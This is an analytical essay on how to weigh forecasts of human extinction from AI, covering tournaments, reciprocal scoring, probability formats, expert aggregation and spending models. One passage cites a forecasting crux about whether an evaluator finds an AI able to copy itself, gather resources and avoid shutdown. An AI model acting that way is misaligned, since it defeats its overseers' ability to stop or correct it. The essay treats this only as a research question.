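People who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. Karger compares this to the start of a curve that may turn out to be flat or exponential, since the early points look much the same in both cases. If two camps make similar short-run forecasts, scoring those forecasts cannot show which camp is right about extinction, however many questions there are.

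The participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look harder for support for their own views when nobody will soon prove them wrong, which could explain this pattern. But someone who sincerely expects slow change followed by very fast change would answer the same way, so the pattern does not show that the worried participants were reasoning badly.

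The missing correlation weakens the claim that the best forecasters consider AI safe, but it doesn't support the opposite claim either. One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest, including the Metaculus website and a group called Samotsvety, gave higher AI risk estimates than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they already held higher estimates when they noticed this. Hadshar gives the Metaculus figure for extinction by 2100 as 1.9%.

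### What the passage of time can settle

If humanity survives AI until 2100, that will favour an extinction estimate of 0.4% over one of 3% by a factor of only 1.03 (0.996 divided by 0.97). It would take 87 independent questions of this kind, all ending in survival, to favour the lower estimate by a factor of ten.

A catastrophe short of extinction would be more informative, because survivors could score the forecasts. The experts gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 0.73%. If it happened, the result would favour the experts by a factor of nearly seven. If it did not, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.05.

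The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the experts' forecast made a "yes" nine times as likely. A "yes" would be strong evidence that the experts had judged the speed of progress better, but it would not show whether AGI is likely to kill everyone.

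### Paying people to predict one another

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so they used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it carefully too.

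This only works if forecasters expect each other to do careful research. The 2021 paper gives an example with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all win by answering zero without any work, 100 million after a quick internet search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they have to do it too to win.

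In an experiment, the researchers randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them questions that would soon resolve. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting what superforecasters would say (reciprocal scoring), and gave the third neither incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward effort, and it can lead people towards the truth when the group whose answers they predict is well informed.

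The method cannot reward anyone for being right where the target group is wrong. A participant who correctly expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, but knew that superforecasters put the probability at 2.3%, would have earned the most by answering 2.3% too.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem. Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer that useful information seldom stays private in a large team. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works well for their example of an article in an obscure language, but poorly for an unpublished test result inside an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

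In the tournament, participants stated their own beliefs without payment and separately predicted, for money, what superforecasters and experts would say. The published medians summarize the unpaid beliefs. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave much lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts.

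Several facts weigh against reading this as evidence that the lower figures are right. The top fifth included only 16 superforecasters and five AI experts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

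The scoring rule may also favour people with low estimates. Many people assume that others think as they do, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's figures. Under the rule proposed in 2021, the prize depends on the squared distance between a person's guess and the other group's median. If that median is 0.38%, a guess of 0.088% is off by 0.29 percentage points and a guess of 3% is off by 2.62. Both guesses are wrong by a large factor, but the squared error of the higher one is about 80 times larger, so it is penalized much more heavily.

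Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who invented the method, argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that it would be worth using even if the gains were small and limited to the next one to five years.

### The search for questions that would change minds

Another way to avoid waiting until 2100 is to look for earlier events that ought to change people's estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, all of whom were domain experts. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

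Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still disagreed.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
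| AI that beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction or other very severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Some of the small change in participants' estimates had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

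The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. Suppose a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other answer would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is still 25%, because anyone who expects their estimate to fall should lower it now. At least half of the people in each group found a question about as informative as this one, but the questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered much less to the other.

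One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If no such finding came by then, the concerned group would worry less. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

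Most of the project's questions will not resolve until 2030, so it is too early to say which side forecast better. The participants expect even those answers to leave most of the disagreement in place. The institute points out that this is partly unavoidable, because if a single question could settle a dispute this large, the two sides would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

The remaining disagreement is about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. Concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. No scored set of forecasts shows which starting point works better for unprecedented events.

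### How the answer format changes tiny probabilities

The tournament's figures may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, several hundred members of the public gave a median 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The researchers then showed the same people examples of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike (about 1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

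Few of these people can have changed their beliefs about AI that much in between. They probably meant "very unlikely" both times and picked a number that seemed small on the scale in front of them. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest figure that remained. Karger gives the similar example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

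The examples may make estimates more or less accurate. In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Deaths from stings and lightning are similar enough that knowing one risk helps in estimating the other, but it isn't obvious that either helps in estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

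When Karger described the experiment in 2024, nobody had run it on superforecasters or AI experts. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous, because a format that lowered superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold would turn 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that AI researchers' answers also changed with the format in every forecasting question of the 2016 survey, though those effects were on dates and ordinary probabilities.

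The lower figure is not automatically the more careful one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, then

P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies an extinction risk of 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The possibility of a mistake then adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the risk, which is 3,000 times the original estimate. Anyone who estimates the risk at 1 in 30 million must therefore be almost certain that they have overlooked nothing. The same allowance for error would barely change an estimate of 3%, so this reasoning counts against extremely low estimates but doesn't support any particular higher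 one.

Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequency they know, such as unusual causes of death. Karger said that in an early version of such an experiment, with a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others. The results could improve how organisers ask about AI risk, but someone who accurately recalls how often lightning kills people may have no insight into AI.

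### AI forecasters

Some AI systems now also have good short-run forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests how well AI systems predict economic and other data series and the outcomes of questions from prediction websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the prediction-website questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

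The superforecasters' forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are being compared with a record that has not been updated. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

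Direct contests avoid this problem and give a similar result. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points per question, according to Metaculus, though the difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by the summer. The Metaculus Cup is a contest of about fifty questions open to both people and AI systems. In the earlier tournament that *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places, according to AFP.

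All these questions resolve quickly. The spring contest used 297 questions about events that Metaculus could score by May of the same year. Nobody has shown that skill at such questions, whether an AI system's or a superforecaster's, carries over to a question that covers the whole century and has no past cases.

There are already signs that forecasting accuracy weakens on questions less remote than extinction. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Alexander also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) when the institute tested them about a year earlier. An estimate of extinction risk depends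 on a chain of such conditions, including how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

The institute is studying cause and effect with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This gives them correct answers about what would have happened, which history cannot provide. They can use those answers to test whether an AI system that forecasts well also understands causes in a simple world with fixed rules, but success would be limited evidence that it understands causes in the real world.

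An AI system can easily answer the hundreds of questions needed to test calibration near 1%, so it could build up a record on rare events that no human panel has the patience for. Before anyone relied on the system's figure for extinction, that record would help to show whether events with base rates, such as floods or bank failures, happen about 1% of the time when the system gives them a 1% chance.

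### Whether misses on AI count against low risk estimates

Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of the risk of extinction from AI in the tournament, and they underestimated AI progress the most. Some readers conclude that the superforecasters' errors about progress discredit their extinction estimates. Others reply that how fast AI improves and how dangerous it is are separate questions.

The first argument is right to the extent that the low estimates depended on slow progress. Some teams in the tournament argued that advanced AI might not arrive in time, because existing methods could stop improving without new breakthroughs. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, about four times as high, while the experts' estimate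 rose from 2% to 6%. Even if superforecasters had conceded the whole argument about progress, their estimate would have been only a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

The fourfold rise may be too large a correction, because the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause. Superforecasters had already given a 1% chance of extinction from all causes in the main tournament, so some of the rise may come from the wording. Or the correction may be too small, because AGI that arrived around 2030 would leave 70 years for something to go wrong before 2100, instead of 30. When the follow-up survey extended the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters' answer rose to 3%.

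The adversarial collaboration supports the second argument. Its sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did, but only a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. They thought killing everyone would remain difficult, society would respond to dangers, and AI would need centuries to displace humans. Benchmark scores do not directly test any of these beliefs, and the participants did not see progress in most AI capabilities as a strong reason to change their minds.

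The misses on AI are therefore a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.4%, probably to around 1%, but little support for a figure like 20%. They count most against the sceptics' expectation that humans will remain the main force in the world until 2450. If AI keeps arriving sooner than forecasters expect, people will have less time to prepare than the sceptics assumed, even if the sceptics are right about how hard it would be to kill everyone.

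## How to turn a track record into a weight

The most accurate participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the risk of extinction, so readers cannot take a single figure from them. One response is to give every AI risk estimate a weight of zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defend this for government policy, though not for academic research or private decisions. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom to them, and that nobody can justify any particular estimate.

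### The case against using the numbers

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past cases, a theory or a personal track record. They argue that all three fail for AI risk.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For extinction through AI, the proposed reference classes, or sets of similar cases, include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The evidence supports their view that there is no agreed class. In the 2023 project that brought concerned experts and sceptics together, the two sides started from different classes and still disagreed after eight weeks.

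Forecasters have less theory and data to work from when they estimate AI risk than astronomers have for large asteroids. Astronomers can estimate that risk because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that estimates of the brain's capacity span orders of magnitude. Even an exact figure would not show whether people could control the resulting system.

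The argument about track records is only partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that an auditor would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference on the rare events. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly a thousand such events are enough to tell them apart under either score. Auditors could collect a thousand rare events such as floods or bank failures, but not a thousand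 that resemble extinction through AI, so the real obstacle is again the lack of a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that happens, so they expect unsure forecasters to report the higher end of a range. But someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should report the average, about 5%, which looks like the high end of the range but correctly states their belief. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a sound rule for making laws, but it doesn't help to find the most accurate estimate.

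### What follows from not knowing

A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This claim is about the same unknown risk, and it is harder to support because it also requires knowing how a policy would change that risk.

Ignorance is not a reason for a high estimate either. Someone who treats extinction and survival as equally likely gets a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who treats extinction, permanent loss of control and a good outcome as equally likely gets 33%, and nothing in the question shows which set of outcomes to use.

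Governments also have to act on some probability. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Counting only the 340 million or so people in the United States, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.003%. A government that believes the programme would work but rejects it is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has written down a number.

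If governments ignore expert estimates, they will probably rely on the absence of an obvious alarm, which also has a track record. When economists forecast in April that the economy would grow the following year, the chance of a recession that year was only about one percentage point lower than usual.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody can derive a precise AI risk estimate or check it directly. This does not show that the risk is low or that expert opinion is uninformative. They make a partial exception themselves, writing that anyone who gives weight to these figures should prefer the forecasting specialists' to the AI experts'. Direct comparisons of forecasters with domain experts, which covered short-range questions, support only a small preference for the forecasters.

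### A correction in log-odds

Readers who give the estimates some weight may still want to correct them for overconfidence, which is easiest to do in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% corresponds to odds of 5/95, or 0.053. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here −2.94. Evidence that multiplies the odds by ten adds 2.3 to the log-odds, wherever they started. Equal steps in log-odds therefore represent equally strong evidence, unlike equal steps in percentage points. The same evidence that raises 0.1% to 1% would raise 5% to about 35%.

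Suppose a reader takes the survey median of 5%, decides that AI researchers are overconfident, and moves the figure halfway towards 50% in log-odds. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94 and those of 50% are 0, so the midpoint is −1.47. That corresponds to odds of 0.23 and a probability of 0.23/1.23, or about 19%.

A second reader also thinks the researchers are overconfident, but moves the figure halfway towards a base rate of 0.1%. The log-odds of 0.1% are −6.91, the midpoint is −4.93, and the corrected probability is about 0.7%. Both readers made the same criticism and applied the same amount of correction, but their results differ by a factor of 26.

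| Reference point | 5% moved a quarter of the way | 5% moved halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

We therefore can't tell which way to adjust experts' estimates just from the claim that they are overconfident. Overconfident estimates are too far from some reference point, and someone has to choose that point. In the geopolitical tournaments 50% was a reasonable choice, because the organisers avoided very likely and very unlikely events, but it is a poor choice for extinction. Moving halfway towards 50% in log odds would also raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 5.8%, and few people who complain of overconfidence have such an increase in mind.

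With no agreed base rate, the only available reference point is what the reader believed before hearing the experts, so correcting the experts' forecast is the same as choosing how much weight to give it. A reader who starts at 1% and hears 10% from a panel would move to 3.2% by giving the panel half the weight in log-odds, or to 5.5% by taking a simple average. The simple average is closer to the panel's higher figure than the log-odds result is, and the gap between the two results widens as the reader's and panel's figures move apart.

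### Medians, means and extremising

Before applying a weight, readers need to combine the experts' answers into one figure, and the method they choose can matter as much as the weight. Suppose five experts estimate a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is 13%, and averaging the log-odds gives 3.5%. If the lowest expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the median and the mean hardly move, but the log-odds average falls to 0.2%, so one person's extreme confidence can dominate that average.

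The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If they are all estimating the same thing with random error, the median is sensible because careless answers have little effect on it. If they hold five different theories, each equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the mean of their estimates. Disagreement about AI risk seems to come largely from different views of how the world works, which is a reason not to ignore the mean of 16% in the 2023 survey. But the mean also gives full weight to high answers that people gave without much thought.

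Extremising, which the Good Judgment Project used, moves a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. It helps only when experts have separate evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends plain averaging when their evidence overlaps heavily.

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate. The correction should move the average away from the base rate, even when that means moving it towards 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is a 30% chance of rain, the corrected forecast should be higher than 30%.

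Evidence suggests that extremising works on questions that resolve. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) reports good results for one version of it on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its model, slight extremising is more likely to help than to hurt.

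For AI risk, the result of extremising depends on the reference point, as it does with the correction for overconfidence. Extremising 5% by a factor of 1.5 in log odds gives 1.2% if the reference point is 50%, but 28% if it is 0.1%. AI researchers also read the same papers and use the same models, so much of their evidence overlaps. And the proof assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated, which nobody has shown for estimates of extinction. These are good reasons not to extremise the survey results.

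### Weighting experts by test questions

Another option is to give more weight to experts with better track records. The best-known procedure is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which engineers and scientists use to estimate risks such as volcanic eruptions and rising seas. Experts first answer test questions, known as seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) explains the scoring. For each question, an expert usually gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

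A statistical test measures how surprising the actual pattern would be for a well-calibrated expert, and its p-value is the calibration score. A second score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

The weights can be very unequal. With 20 questions, an expert whose results fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four ranges gets the top calibration score of 1. An expert with 3, 7, 7 and 3 gets 0.10. An expert with two more surprises at each end, or 5, 5, 5 and 5, gets about 0.00014, which is lower by a further factor of about 750.

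In 45 studies that Cooke and Louis Goossens examined, this method beat equal weighting in 44 and beat both equal weighting and the single best expert in 27. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens scored the results with the method's own formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. The results therefore do not show how much the method would improve answers to new questions.

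The small number of test questions is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a warning that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Questions provide even less information when they share a cause. Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, a test meant to fail 5% of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them.

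Adding more questions of the same kind does not solve this. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more evidence than about 15 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for AI benchmarks, the limit is below five.

Good test questions closely resemble the question of interest. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future ones. Test questions of that quality exist for AI capabilities, revenue and computing power, but not for extinction.

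Readers can still use a forecaster's record on test questions to weigh the part of an estimate that those questions resemble. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 2% chance of extinction if it arrives, for a total of 1.6%. Another gives 30% and 20%, for a total of 6%. If the first has a much better record on AI progress, that record supports the 80% but not the 2%. A reader who adopts the 80% and averages the two conditional risks, which gives 11%, gets a total of 8.8%, higher than either expert's. A better record on progress can therefore raise the overall estimate even when the expert who holds it gave the lower total.

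### Selection and incentives

People who think AI is dangerous may choose to study it, so experts' average estimate may partly reflect what they believed before they became experts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people enter AI research because they think the technology can change the world, and that in the AI safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They don't measure either effect.

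The available figures show that groups differ, but not why. In the 2012–13 poll, the average risk estimate among people at a conference on artificial general intelligence was four times as high as among members of a Greek AI association. The gap could reflect who enters the field, what they know, or both. To separate the two, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they entered the field and again some years later.

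Two findings count against assuming that specialists always exaggerate. Specialists in nuclear proliferation overestimated it less than non-specialists did. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave very low estimates of AI risk, and only 9% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasters as a group lean towards worry because many of them belong to that movement.

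People who build AI have financial reasons both to overstate its risk and to understate it. Talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, and it can lead to strict rules, which may hurt small competitors more than a large company that can afford to comply. But it can also lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a halt to development.

The evidence that companies present their systems' capabilities favourably is stronger than the evidence that they misstate the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard. It also reports that OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. On the standing panel, however, company staff predicted about the same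 progress on average as economists and academic computer scientists.

None of this measures how incentives affect estimates of extinction. Someone's employment at an AI company is a reason to give their estimate less weight, but not to assume it is too high or too low. Agreement among company leaders also adds little evidence, since they share many incentives and acquaintances.

### When a tenfold difference matters

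After all these adjustments, a reader may still be unable to choose between two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Each possible action is worth taking above some level of risk, and the uncertainty changes the decision only if the two estimates fall on opposite sides of that level.

Jones's model shows where the level might be for public spending. It assumes a single risk of extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model counts only the lives of people alive today.

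| Risk of extinction with no spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | None |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Raising the risk estimate from 0.5% to 2% changes how much to spend, but both estimates justify spending far more than 1% of GDP. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% changes whether to spend at all, because Jones's approximate rule puts the threshold for spending at a risk of about 0.3%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates of extinction from AI by 2050 were 0.03% for superforecasters and 1.1% for AI experts. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so whether to spend at all depends on which group is closer to right.

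The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much, and nobody has good data on it. If the spending worked only a fifth as well as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero even at a 1% risk. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

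These results partly answer another objection from Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare concern about AI risk to Pascal's wager. In the wager, an infinite loss justifies any precaution, however unlikely the loss. In Jones's model, future generations have no value and the best level of spending is zero when the risk is very small, so the case for spending doesn't depend on an infinite loss.

Values can matter more than the probability of extinction in deciding whether to build advanced AI at all. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for 30% annual economic growth. That risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the highest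 acceptable risk is 45% with a coefficient of 1, 0.28% with 1.5, and about 0.001% with 2. Jones found a similar pattern in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where a planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

A planner with a coefficient of 1 would accept either a 0.5% or a 5% risk, and one with a coefficient of 1.5 would reject both. This modest difference in values reverses the decision, even though a tenfold difference in the risk estimate does not. A tenfold difference would matter to a planner with a coefficient of 1.5 if the estimates were 0.1% and 1%. Growiec and Prettner compare only building such AI with never building it, so these limits do not show whether it would be better to wait and make it safer first.

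Some measures are cheap enough to be worthwhile at any of these estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems and track their capabilities, because this would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented on their essay added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that only hired experts and monitored AI might not meet that standard. Strict near-term limits on AI development could meet it, but their high cost would be harder to justify if the risk is closer to 0.1% than to 10%. A tenfold error in the estimate therefore matters most for policies like these.
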